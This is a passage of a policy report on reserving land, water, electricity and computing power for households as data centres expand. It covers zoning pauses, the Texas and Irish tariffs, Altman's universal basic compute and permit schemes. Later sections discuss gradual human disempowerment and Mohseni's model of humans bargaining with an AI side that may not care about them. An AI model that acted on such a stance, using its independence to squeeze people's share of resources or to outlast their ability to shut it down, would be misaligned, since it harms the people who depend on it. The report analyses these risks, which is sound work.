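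Power plants could change this. If solar panels supplied all 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, they would need about two million acres, assuming seven acres per megawatt and panels that average a quarter of their full output. If data centres' consumption then kept growing by 22% a year, the rate that Berkeley Lab projects for their grid connections up to 2030, by the mid-2040s the panels would cover as much land as ethanol corn does now. Gas and nuclear plants need far less land, and growth at this rate may well stop, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. It shows roughly the scale at which a data centre's bid for land could start to set the price of grain, as it does in the invented example of the acre.

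The readers who call Smith's worry about food silly are right for now, but they could be wrong in twenty years. A rule reserving land for food today would affect ethanol long before it affected AI. One reader thought that ending the requirement to blend ethanol into petrol would free enough land for all of food, data centres and solar farms.

Housing differs because homes need land in particular places. Another reader pointed out that most data centres are near large cities such as Washington, Dallas, Chicago and Phoenix. The Aurora site could hold about 860 homes at eight per acre. Rents can also rise when no housing land is lost. According to Kern, they are up nearly 50% in Abilene, the Texas city where OpenAI's Stargate campus is being built. A construction boom brings in workers who need housing, and reserving land for homes helps only if somebody builds them.

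### Water, and who gets it first

Data centres use little water compared with farms. In their 2024 energy report, Berkeley Lab researchers estimated that US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, mostly for cooling. The US Geological Survey put irrigation at 118 billion gallons a day in 2015, so a year of direct use by data centres equalled less than four hours of irrigation. Power stations consumed about another 211 billion gallons to supply the data centres, which brings the total to roughly two days of irrigation. Some irrigation water flows back into rivers, which narrows the gap a bit.

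A town with a single aquifer can still run short of water, and officials may not know how much a local data centre uses. In September 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's water agency to audit data centres' water use and penalise companies that hadn't filled in its water surveys, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026).

Water law already contains something like a reserve. California's water code ranks domestic use as the highest use of water and irrigation as the next highest, and the state's water board and courts apply this ranking when they weigh competing claims. Homes come first however much industry would pay, and lower-ranking users have to give way when demand rises, but the policy doesn't set aside a specific quantity of water. South Africa goes further and sets water aside by law for basic needs. These protections are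 weaker against data centres that buy from a city's mains, as many do, because they may draw on the same water right as nearby homes. The city would need its own rule about which customers to cut back.

### Zoning

Noah Smith named zoning as the tool for reserving land. A zoning code lists the uses that a council permits in each district, so an owner in a farming or residential zone can't sell land for a data centre at any price. The council decides which land to reserve and can reverse that decision. When demand rises, the land stays reserved but the price of other land goes up, which gives owners and councils more reason to rezone. A conservation easement is harder to reverse because the landowner sells or donates the right to build, and later owners can't get it back by lobbying the council.

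One reader predicted that every place would zone for "humans" and that developers would then spend years seeking exceptions. Local governments have started to prove him right. By August 2026, most states had at least one city or county trying to pause data centres (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*). When Mooresville, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month pause in November, 56 other municipalities in the state already had pauses (WFAE, 2026, *Mooresville approves 12-month moratorium on new data center projects*). Californian local governments passed or proposed at least 26 bans, pauses or resolutions between June and October (La Nación, *California cities pull the plug on data centers*).

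Few of these rules reserve anything for people. Riverside's zoning code doesn't list data centres as an approved use even in industrial areas, according to KVCR's *Moreno Valley, Riverside take steps to restrict data center development* (2026), but keeping them off industrial land doesn't create homes or farms. Neighbouring Moreno Valley adopted a 45-day pause while it considers a permanent ban, because California law requires a city to go through a formal zoning process before imposing one.

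Aurora came closer to Smith's idea by restricting data centres in some areas and not others. In November 2026 its council stopped reviewing data centre applications for most of the city until the end of September 2027, or until it writes permanent rules, but left undeveloped land to the east open for them. City documents described the boundary as a buffer for residential areas. Hours before the pause took effect, Microsoft filed an application for a data centre of about 385,000 square feet, OUT FRONT Magazine reported. Councils usually have to debate a reserve in public before they adopt it, so developers get some warning.

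Councils and legislatures also change their minds. In New Mexico, Representative Nathan Small helped negotiate the 2025 provision that cleared the way for Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus for Oracle and OpenAI. He now supports a statewide moratorium, which might last 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). A colleague who had wanted a moratorium earlier accused House leaders of adopting the idea to dilute it.

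### Making data centres pay, and cutting them off first

Regulators can put very large users on a separate tariff, with its own prices and contract terms. A utility commission usually decides the terms. The tariff protects households from paying for lines built to serve those users, but it doesn't reserve any electricity. Data centres can still buy as much as they like when demand rises, but they have to pay for the expansion.

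The main test is in Texas, where Senate Bill 6, which became law in 2025, requires large users to prove that they control a site, disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state and cover most of the grid upgrades they need, according to Kern. State regulators published a draft standard contract in November 2026. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that a data centre would pay the full cost of its own connection, make non-refundable contributions towards transmission, and face a minimum bill based on the peak power it had contracted for. Without the minimum bill, a company that asked for 500 megawatts and used 200 would leave other customers paying for the unused equipment. Comments on the draft were open until 14 December, so its effect on bills is not yet known.

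In the Texas model, though, even a perfect tariff of this kind would solve only the smaller part of the problem. Zhou and colleagues attribute 0.52 of the 1.64 cents to transmission charges. The other 1.12 cents comes from the wholesale market, where data centres push up the price that every electricity retailer pays, and making data centres fund their own lines would not prevent that increase.

New supply does more to protect households. When the researchers let developers build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase for households fell from 1.64 to 0.92 cents. Ireland now requires something similar. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, according to its Central Statistics Office, and for several years new ones around Dublin had struggled to get a grid connection. In December 2025 Ireland's energy regulator decided that a new data centre must provide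 generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power it requests. It must also match 80% of its annual use with additional renewable electricity from within Ireland. The policy doesn't reserve electricity for homes, but each new data centre must provide roughly as much capacity as it takes.

When data centres build their own power plants, part of their competition with households shifts from grid electricity to gas and turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch. It also calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% more capacity than it would otherwise need, to stay reliable. Households might keep their share of the grid's electricity and still pay more for gas, or wait longer for a new power station.

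Senate Bill 6 also contains a real but narrow reserve. Large users must let the grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), cut them off in an emergency. During those hours, power goes to homes whatever a data centre would pay, but the rule does not lower bills the rest of the year. If data centres grow, ERCOT has more demand that it can switch off. How often the rule would matter depends on what Texas builds. In the Texas model, if companies add only power stations and batteries, some part of the grid runs so short that prices pass the legal ceiling in 136 to 407 three-hour periods each season. If they also add transmission lines, this happens in one to three periods.

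### Pauses, caps and the moratorium that Sanders wants

New York is one of two states that have gone beyond local bans. On 14 July 2026 its governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order halting new data centre projects of more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). The halt lasts a year (Hale, 2026, *New York becomes the first US state to ban hyperscaler data centers*). In December the legislature was sending her a bill with stricter permanent rules (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

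Texas had two pauses. On 3 August, Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections, and ERCOT stopped approving power for new ones of 75 megawatts or more. On 21 September, he told the environmental agency to stop issuing permits as well. The agency resumed in mid-November, before ERCOT had published its findings, and one of its first permits went to SpaceX. According to the National Law Review, there was no public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted its pause. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December.

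The audit followed many speculative requests. ERCOT's queue held more than 474 gigawatts, over five times the state's record demand, and the head of the utility commission said much of it would never arrive. *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (Patel, 2026) reports an estimate by BloombergNEF, a research firm, that the pause could delay 49.8 gigawatts and cost projects up to $15 billion. There is no comparable estimate of what households gained. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November, has promised a moratorium as soon as she takes office in January.

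Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a nationwide moratorium on new data centres, and Smith proposed his reserve as the alternative. A moratorium is far simpler to run because officials only have to check whether anybody is building, whereas a reserve requires them to estimate what households need. A moratorium also allows time to write better rules, which is how New York and Texas justify theirs.

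But a moratorium reserves no power for households. Another buyer, such as an aluminium smelter, can take the power a cancelled data centre would have used, and existing data centres can use more. In one Berkeley Lab scenario, the same equipment uses about 20% more electricity than in the main forecast, because companies keep it busier and it draws more power when idle. Where a grid has spare capacity, turning away a large customer also leaves households to cover more of the fixed costs. A reserve would set aside a share for households and let data centres buy from the rest.

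A cap on the total power or land that data centres may use falls somewhere between the two, and reserves the rest for other users. A legislature or grid operator would set the cap and divide it among companies, perhaps by auction. When demand for AI rises, the price of a share of the cap goes up instead of the price of electricity.

A modest cap might do nearly as much for household bills as a severe one, at a much lower cost to the industry. Zhou and colleagues reran their model with only part of the announced Texas demand. The wholesale increase for households was 1.12 cents with all of it, 0.76 with three-quarters, 0.71 with half and 0.67 with a quarter. Dropping a quarter of that demand removed about a third of the increase, and dropping another half removed hardly any more. These results come from one model and one summer's weather, so they may not hold more widely.

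### A fixed amount or a fixed share

Anyone writing a reserve has to decide whether to protect a fixed quantity or a percentage. According to the Berkeley Lab forecast, American users other than data centres will need about 4,850 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from about 3,900 in 2024. If Congress had reserved a fixed 3,900 for them, they would have to bid against data centres for the other 950 in 2030.

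Suppose Congress had reserved for users other than data centres the share of electricity they had in 2024, about 95%. Applied to the 5,500 terawatt-hours forecast for 2030, that would give them about 5,240, nearly 400 more than they need, and leave data centres about 260 instead of 649. In practice, power companies wouldn't build plants to generate electricity nobody would buy, so total generation would shrink and the reserved share would tightly cap the electricity available for AI.

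The choice between reserving a fixed amount and reserving a share looks different for other resources. The amount of land hardly changes, so reserving 30 acres out of 100 is much the same as reserving 30%. Water supplies can fall. If a town reserves 30 units out of 100 for households and a drought halves the supply, households keep all 30, but under a 30% rule they'd keep 15. A fixed amount is safer in a shortage, while a share lets people benefit when the supply grows. A government could combine the two by guaranteeing whichever is larger.

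It could also give households priority instead of choosing a number, so that they take what they need and everyone else competes for the rest. The Texas emergency rule and California's water policy both work this way. The difficulty is deciding what counts as household use. Charging a car probably does, but running chips that a homeowner keeps in the garage and rents to an AI company probably shouldn't.

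In the model where companies add both power stations and lines, Texas households would get all their electricity but still pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour. To protect their bills, a reserve would have to fix a price as well as a quantity, for example by requiring certain power stations to sell to households at cost. The owners of those stations would lose whatever data centres would have paid above that price, much as the landowner does in the example of the acre.

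## How could computing power be set aside for people?

Reserving computing power would give people income, and perhaps the use of AI for their own work. They don't need it to stay alive, as they might need a town's electricity. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows, which is a good reason for people to want a share of that computing power. But most proposals are vague about what a person would own.

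### Altman's slice of GPT-7

The best-known version of this idea comes from Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, would have to hand over some of the compute. Early in 2024 he predicted that compute would be "the currency of the future" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). That May, on the All-In podcast, he wondered whether the future might look more like universal basic compute than universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everybody. Everyone would get a slice of the compute behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He said people would get part of the productivity, "not dollars" (Swell AI, *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*). Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income* (2024) helped the idea spread quickly, but Altman didn't explain how it would work.

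Altman put numbers on the idea in July 2025, when the comedian Theo Von interviewed him for This Past Weekend's *#599* (2025). He imagined a world that can generate 20 quintillion tokens a year, tokens being the words or parts of words that an AI model reads and writes. Markets would allocate 12 quintillion as usual, and the world's 8 billion people would split the other 8 quintillion equally. Altman put each person's share at 1 trillion tokens, though his figures work out to 1 billion. People could use their tokens, sell them or pool them with other people's for something like an art project.

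Eight quintillion tokens divided among eight billion people is 1 billion each, not 1 trillion. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents per million tokens, a billion tokens would sell for $100 and a trillion for $100,000, so the error makes a small yearly bonus look like a comfortable salary. Giving everyone a trillion would take 8 sextillion tokens, which at that price would cost $800 trillion, about seven times what the world economy produces in a year. Altman did say he was making up a huge number, and that the idea was crazy and maybe bad.

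By 2026 Altman was less specific again. On 30 April he told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, that he no longer believed in universal basic income as strongly as he once had, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, quotes his alternative as "collective ownership that could be in compute or in equities or something else". Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, took this as support for universal basic compute or public wealth funds, though "something else" could include many other kinds of assets.

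His reason has stayed about the same. In 2025 he said he wouldn't want just a monthly cheque, but a share in whatever AI creates, so that he'd be part of something that grows. That is a reason to give people ownership. Yet in another interview, covered by the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny in *Lidé kvůli AI pracovat nepřestanou, naopak budou ještě víc zaneprázdněni*, he proposed free access to computing power instead of money. People with free access to an AI model can't necessarily sell that access, and they don't own anything that grows.

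### What a person would hold

Altman's remarks fit at least three designs. A person could hold the right to run a particular model, such as GPT-7. She could hold a quantity of processing, measured in tokens or in hours on a certain kind of chip. Or she could hold a percentage of all AI capacity.

The 2025 version could be either of the last two, because Altman didn't say whether the 8 quintillion tokens would stay fixed or grow with the total. Eight quintillion out of 20 quintillion is 40%, so each of 8 billion people would get one twenty-billionth of the world's output. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*, summarised the proposal as a portion of the world's capacity, which suggests a percentage.

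Reserving a fixed amount of land is much the same as reserving a fixed share of it, but for computing power the two diverge within a few years. Suppose a country has 100 people and 1,000 chips, and each chip does 100 tasks a day that sell for 10 cents each. If the government reserves 40% of the capacity for people, each person's portion can be defined as 400 tasks a day, four chips or 0.4% of the total, and all three are worth $40 a day.

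Now suppose the country builds ten times as many chips, replacing the old ones except where somebody has a right to them. The new chips are four times as fast, and better software makes every chip, old or new, do five times as much. Total capacity grows 200-fold and the price of a task falls to a tenth of a cent, so the country spends twice as much on AI as before.

| What each person holds | Tasks a day, before | Tasks a day, after | Worth a day, before | Worth a day, after |
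|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks a day | 400 | 400 | $40 | $0.40 |
| Four of the original chips | 400 | 2,000 | $40 | $2 |
| 0.4% of all capacity | 400 | 80,000 | $40 | $80 |

Someone entitled to a fixed number of AI tasks gains nothing from better chips or software, while someone who owns four old chips gains only from better software. Someone who holds a percentage of total computing capacity gains from both, and her income rises exactly as fast as the country's spending on AI. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power devoted to frontier AI models is doubling every six months. If total capacity grew at that pace, it would multiply 200-fold in under four years.

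A right to run GPT-7 would age differently. The model would still draft letters as well as ever, but once a cheaper and better one was on sale, nobody would pay much for time on it. The 400 tasks have likewise lost 99% of their price but none of their usefulness. A fixed quantity might therefore suit someone who wants AI for her own paperwork, but it doesn't suit someone who hopes to live on the income from selling it.

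The fall in the price of computing power is an assumption, and it doesn't happen in Restrepo's long-run model. In that model, a fixed amount of computing power would bring its holder a steady income, much like the workers' wage. She wouldn't get poorer, but her share of the growing economy would shrink toward zero. If land prices rose with the economy, she would have trouble paying for land.

A percentage is harder to administer because somebody has to measure the total. Counting tokens would leave out the chips a company uses to train its next model, so a company could shrink the public's portion by training more and selling less. Altman has also pointed out, in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, that tokens may come from bigger or smaller models and cost more or less accordingly. A government that promised everybody a billion tokens could therefore keep its promise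 with the cheapest model available. Measuring chips, weighted by speed, would avoid both problems but would require knowing where the chips are.

### Permits to build chips and robots

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes detailed scenarios of the future of AI, wants governments to control how much compute exists and share out the money. In its 2026 scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls the scenario Plan A because it recommends this course, and it doesn't claim to be predicting it.

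The economists Jakub Growiec, Klaus Prettner and Maciej Szkróbka examine the permit scheme in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. Under the scheme, countries first agree to keep AI-run industry inside special economic zones and to cap the total number of robots and amount of compute that may be produced. A company then has to buy a permit before it builds either. Governments auction the permits, and companies can trade them afterwards. The state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend".

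Under this plan, the companies that buy permits own what they build and keep the earnings. Citizens get money from the limit on AI but no compute, and the state doesn't own chips or rent them out. So the plan is a reserve only in a loose sense.

The size of the dividend depends on how tight the cap is. Suppose a chip costs $20,000 to build and run over its life and earns $50,000. A company would pay up to $30,000 for the permit, and if enough companies compete, the permit will sell for roughly that much. A million permits a year would raise $30 billion, or about $110 for each of the roughly 270 million American adults. Without a cap, companies would keep building until the last chip earned only the $20,000 it cost, and a permit would be worth nothing.

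The cap might also protect wages, because Noah Smith's argument about comparative advantage depends on this kind of limit on AI. The three economists don't consider this effect, perhaps because they are comparing ways to share income.

Plan A's figures are far bigger than $110. The government would give most of the permit fees to American adults, starting at $45,000 each in 2032 and reaching $1 million by 2035, according to Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab*. The first payment alone would cost about $12 trillion, roughly two-fifths of what the US economy now produces in a year. The scenario can afford this because world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with the caps in place, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's post. Payments this large are only as plausible as that growth, though a smaller version of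 the scheme would work the same way.

Growiec and his coauthors conclude that the permits amount to a tax on capital, specifically compute and robots, combined with a universal basic income that rises and falls with permit revenue. They argue that this income would keep pace with income from capital, whereas a fixed cash payment would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy. They also argue that companies would find the charge harder to evade than an ordinary tax because they have to pay before they build, especially if officials watch the zones closely. However, a small group would still own the machines, so in their comparison permits reduce inequality of income but not inequality of ownership.

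Their reasons also apply to Altman's idea. In their model, output needs both physical machines and instructions for them. People now supply many of the instructions. Once AI can supply all of them, software can be copied onto any available hardware, so instructions become plentiful and machines limit output. The share of income going to owners of compute and robots then rises towards 100%, while the share going to AI software falls towards zero. That's why they rank a tax on tokens as the least effective policy they looked at. They don't assess universal basic compute, but by their reasoning a claim on the hardware should hold its value far better than a claim on one company's model.

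### Equal budgets for people's AI agents

If AI agents do people's shopping, booking and bargaining, people who can spend more on their agents' bids will get better deals. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, led by Nenad Tomašev, discussed giving every user's agent the same starting amount of a special currency to spend in such markets. They drew on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who in 1981 imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island's resources by auction. Each person gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction continues until nobody prefers someone else's bundle.

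Giving everyone an equal budget of credits reserves buying power for each person in one market. If a clinic offers ten appointments and 50 people's agents each have 100 credits to bid, the appointments go to the people who care most about being seen this week, since they'll give up other things to bid high. If agents could bid in dollars, the appointments might go to the ten richest people.

If people can buy credits, the rich will buy more of them and budgets will no longer be equal. If they can't, credits won't help with rent or groceries unless landlords and shops agree to take them. Even with equal budgets, an agent running on a lot of compute may find bargains that an agent running on less would miss, so a government that wanted equal bargaining might also have to equalise compute.

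### Capacity that governments already set aside

Several governments reserve computing power for researchers and small companies, but not for everybody. The US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners that contributed computing time, models and data. Researchers apply with a project, and those who are accepted use the resources for free.

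Britain built its own machines, including Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in 2025 and has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Researchers compete for time on it. The European Union had chosen 19 sites for its "AI factories" by October 2025. Start-ups and small firms can use the supercomputers at these sites free of charge, and large requests get a fuller review than small trial runs.

India relies on private suppliers. Under the IndiaAI Mission, cloud companies had made about 38,000 chips available by 2025, and the government paid up to 40% of the cost for start-ups, academics and other users it approved. These users paid around 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar.

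All of these programmes choose among applicants because an equal split would give each person very little computing time. If Isambard-AI ran every hour of the year, it would provide about 48 million chip-hours, or some 40 minutes a year for each of Britain's 69 million people. India's 38,000 chips would provide about 14 minutes a person. Hardly anybody can do much with 14 minutes except sell them, but a scientist can do something useful with 10,000 hours.

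These reserves are also fixed in size. Isambard-AI will have 5,448 chips until the government buys more, and those chips will make up a smaller share of the world's capacity each year. Britain promised in January 2025 to expand its public research computing twentyfold by 2030. If capacity elsewhere doubled every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years, so the public share would still shrink greatly.

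### Would people rather have the money?

TechSpot doubted in 2024 that many people would welcome being given compute, particularly if it replaced a monthly cash payment. Weeks objects that nobody can pay rent with compute. People can spend cash on rent or groceries, or donate it to a campaign against the people whose taxes funded it.

The objection is strongest if the holder isn't allowed to sell her compute. If she can sell it for cash, the only remaining problems are the trouble of selling and the risk that the price drops just before rent is due. People with no savings would be hurt most by a price drop.

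Altman funded some of the evidence on cash, an OpenResearch study that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Weeks reports that they worked about 1.3 hours less a week and spent more on healthcare and education, and that an early improvement in their sense of well-being had faded by the second year. Nobody in the study received compute, so it doesn't show whether people would prefer compute or cash. A billion tokens at 10 cents per million would cost $100, about what each participant received every three days.

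The best argument for giving people compute is that it would pay more just when they needed more. In the invented example of the acre, the worker could afford only half the grain she needed. A right to the earnings of a fifth of an acre of data centre would pay for all of it, even if those earnings and the price of grain both doubled, whereas a fixed cash payment would then buy only half as much. But a cash payment tied to data centres' earnings would work just as well, so this is an argument for giving people a percentage of those earnings rather than paying them in processing time.

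If AI companies ration access or keep their best models for themselves, a small business with a legal right to computing capacity could keep working, while one given cash instead might be unable to buy any.

### Who runs the chips

That advantage holds only if people can enforce the right against the company that runs the chips. In 2025 Altman suggested that people might all get rich just from free access to a very capable model, without owning "the cluster itself", meaning the data centre. But the company would then decide which model they get, what the model refuses to do and how many tokens it uses on each answer. Weeks describes the choice between government cheques and a compute stake from OpenAI as the difference between being a citizen and being a customer. She is also wary of proposals that depend on infrastructure the proposers own.

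OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper calls for a "Right to AI", which it compares to electricity and internet access. Households don't own a share of the power station, but a regulator usually sets the terms on which the power company serves them, and a right to AI would need something similar. A law could also define the right as an amount of chip time that any data centre must honour, so that holders could switch companies. Publicly owned machines like Isambard-AI would make people dependent on the government instead of a company. It is a separate question whether holding compute would give people any influence over the companies.

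### If everybody sold

Most people would probably sell their share, since few have a use for a billion tokens a year. If 40% of capacity were reserved, AI companies would buy 60% from the data centres' owners and the other 40% from the public. The chips would do the same work as before. The owners would lose 40% of their revenue, and everybody would get an equal part of it. Universal basic compute with full resale would therefore be very close to a tax on data centres that pays for a basic income.

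It would also discourage building, as a tax does. A data centre that costs $70 and earns $100 is worth building, but if the owner has to give away 40% of its capacity, it earns only $60. It wouldn't be worth building until the price of compute had risen by about 17%. Altman hasn't said who would bear this cost. Governments could pay the owners for the reserved capacity, which would pass the cost to taxpayers.

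Selling a year's allotment does much less harm than selling the right itself. Someone who sells this year's tokens gets another billion next year, but someone who sells every future year's tokens for a lump sum has neither tokens nor money once she has spent it. Growiec and his coauthors think that shares of universal basic capital shouldn't be transferable at all, because their effect on inequality would otherwise collapse. A compute right could let people sell each year's tokens but not the right itself, much as a pensioner can spend her pension but often can't sell it.

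## Would a reserved share give people bargaining power?

Someone who sells their yearly allotment of compute has an income but doesn't necessarily have influence over the companies that buy it. Workers usually have some influence as well as an income, because their employers would lose something if they left.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argued that workers have bargaining power because they are indispensable. He drew on incomplete contracts theory, which studies deals too complicated to write down in full. In such deals, a person who controls something the others can't do without gets a higher income and a say in decisions. For most workers that thing is knowledge. Nobody can hold all the knowledge needed to run even a medium-sized business, so companies have to spread decisions among many people, and the law can't transfer what a worker knows to her employer. Once that knowledge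 is in software, one company can own all of it.

Brynjolfsson wrote that an automated economy could still share its output widely, but the people receiving it would be in a weak position if somebody later decided to give them less. He compared this to free trade, where economists proposed opening markets and compensating the workers who lost out, but the winners gained power and went back on the compensation.

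His remedy was to build AI that helps people do new things instead of AI that replaces people. The aim of a reserve would be to make people indispensable again by giving them something else that AI's owners need. But land, power and chips are less secure than knowledge, because their holders can sell them and governments can seize them.

### Serving people because they are useful

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from workplaces to whole societies. People steer economies and governments deliberately by voting, striking or boycotting. Economies and governments also serve people because they need people to run, which the paper calls implicit alignment. For example, shops sell coffee because customers have money to spend, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work.

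Governments need people too. A government funded by income tax gains from educating its citizens, and one that relies on human soldiers and police risks them refusing to fire on a crowd. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. If AI does most of the work and generates most of the tax revenue, and machines do the policing, governments will need people less, even if no AI system ever sets out to harm anyone.

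Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on revenue from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, also compare these states to governments and companies that would earn most of their money from AI. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive a government's declining need for its citizens' taxes.

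*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, points to politics as the protection against this kind of disempowerment, because humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments are reluctant to cut pensions, for example, because pensioners vote in large numbers, even though most of them no longer work. However, pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire themselves. No country has yet had an electorate in which hardly anybody's work was needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections in such a country might continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

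### What people's help is worth

Brynjolfsson and Kulveit's group describe this loss of influence in words. Mohseni puts it into a bargaining model with humans on one side and the whole population of AI systems on the other. If AI remains a tool, the other side is the people who control it, so the model also covers Noah Smith's worry about owners outbidding everyone else. The two sides divide a fixed stock of resources. If the AI side doesn't care about people at all, three quantities determine whether a deal can leave them better off than before AI:

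- **Independence** is the fraction of its full output that the AI side could produce without people. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it doesn't need people at all. Its dependence on people is 1 minus this number.
- **The cost people can impose** is the output the AI side would lose in a conflict if bargaining failed, for example because people shut down data centres. Mohseni measures it as a fraction of the most the AI side could produce with all the resources.
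- **The share people need** is the share of resources that would leave them exactly as well off as they were before AI.

The AI side will accept a deal that leaves people better off than before only if what it would lose without them, plus any further losses they can impose on it, is greater than the share they need.

Mohseni's calculations use a specific formula for human welfare:

welfare = 1 − e^(−s × x)

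Here x is people's share of the resources, and s is how many times as productive those resources are in human hands as they were before AI. Before AI, people had all the resources, so x and s were both 1. People are as well off as before whenever s × x equals 1, so they need a share of 1/s. If AI makes the resources five times as productive in human hands, people need a fifth of them.

Suppose the AI side could produce 100 units of whatever it wants if it had all the resources and people's full help. Suppose also that people will help as long as they get at least a small share, say 5%, and that for now they have no way to harm the AI side.

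| Independence | Output without people | Output after giving people 20% | Most it would give up for their help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 80 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 80 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 80 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 80 | 10% |

At an independence of 0.7, the AI side gains 10 units by giving people the fifth of the resources they need. At 0.9, it would lose 10 units by doing so, and the most it would offer is a tenth. At five times the productivity, a tenth of the resources is worth half of what people had before AI. Exchange alone can't keep people at their old standard of living once independence passes 0.8.

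Making the AI more capable doesn't change this limit. If it produced twice as much from the same resources, every output figure in the table would double and the two sides would still break even at 0.8. Smith's argument from comparative advantage doesn't remove the limit either. Comparative advantage means that people add something to what AI can produce, but Mohseni points out that they must add more than the share they need. Competition between AI companies for people's help could raise what people get, but only up to the amount in the last column of the table.

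People's ability to impose costs on the AI side can partly make up for its reduced dependence on them. Suppose independence is 0.9, so the AI side could produce 90 of the 100 units without people, and a conflict would cost it 15. Refusing a deal would leave it with 75, so it would rather give people their fifth and keep 80. Mohseni doesn't count this as a relationship that benefits both sides, because the AI side would have 90 if people weren't there. The deal is also fragile, because if AI became ten times as capable and people could still destroy only 15 units, they would be threatening just 1.5% of its possible output, which would be too little to secure their fifth.

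People might remain useful even after their work isn't needed, because they save. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, study an economy that uses workers' savings to help pay for further automation. "Breakaway" comes when income from machines and AI labour generates enough saving to pay for the remaining automation. Automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers total output, because it shifts income towards the owners of machines. Investors may also start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them. In Mohseni's terms, reliance on workers' savings is another kind of dependence that can end.

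### Falling behind while still needed

Two sides may not reach a deal even if it would leave both better off. Mohseni assumes they split the gains according to the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that picks the split with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. A separate number gives more weight to one side's gain, to represent advantages such as patience, speed or the ability to commit to a position.

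When nearly all the bargaining weight is on the AI side, people get barely more than they would if talks failed, or just enough to keep them working if that is more. Suppose independence is only 0.5, resources are five times as productive, and a breakdown would leave people with half their old welfare. The AI side can then keep about 92% of the resources. People will accept the other 8%, which leaves them half as well off as before AI, because refusing would be no better. This happens even though the AI side would lose nearly half its output without them.

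In Mohseni's example transition, AI makes resources three times as productive, so people need only a third of them to keep their old standard of living. A deal that gives them that much remains possible until independence reaches 0.67. But the AI side's bargaining power grows as independence rises, and people fall below their old standard when independence is only about 0.34. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of the model's parameters. Such a deal was possible in 62% of them even if the AI side didn't care about people, and the two sides reached one in 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose, so they aren't probabilities.

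The model doesn't establish that any of this will happen. Mohseni assumes that as AI becomes more capable, it needs people less and gains bargaining power, while a breakdown harms people more and reduces AI's output by a smaller fraction. He gives reasons for these assumptions but doesn't derive them. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, for example, AI's dependence on people may never end. The limit in the table needs fewer assumptions than the results on bargaining power because it follows from which deals each side would accept, not from the Nash formula.

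### A reserve to live on

Mohseni doesn't discuss reserves, so applying his model to them is this report's analysis. If a reserve of farmland, homes and household electricity were large enough and nobody could override it, people would keep their old standard of living even without a deal.

A secure living can improve people's terms while AI still needs them, much as a strike fund helps a union hold out. Suppose independence is 0.5, resources are five times as productive and the two sides have equal bargaining power. If people would lose half their old welfare when bargaining broke down, they get about 24% of the resources under the Nash formula. If a reserve means they would lose nothing, they get about 33%.

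This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more independent of people. At an independence level of 0.9, AI's owners would give up at most a tenth of the resources for people's help. People already have the equivalent of a fifth from the reserve, so no deal would benefit both sides. People could still live on the reserve, but AI's owners would have little to gain by making them an offer.

Smith's kind of reserve can't give people leverage because it isn't for sale. In the town with 100 megawatts, a data centre can never buy the households' 30, so its owners lose nothing when the households keep it. To gain leverage, the town would have to control electricity that the data centre already uses and could lose. The town could have both a reserve and leverage by keeping 30 megawatts permanently for households and leasing some of the other 70 on terms it can revise.

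### A reserve that AI's owners need

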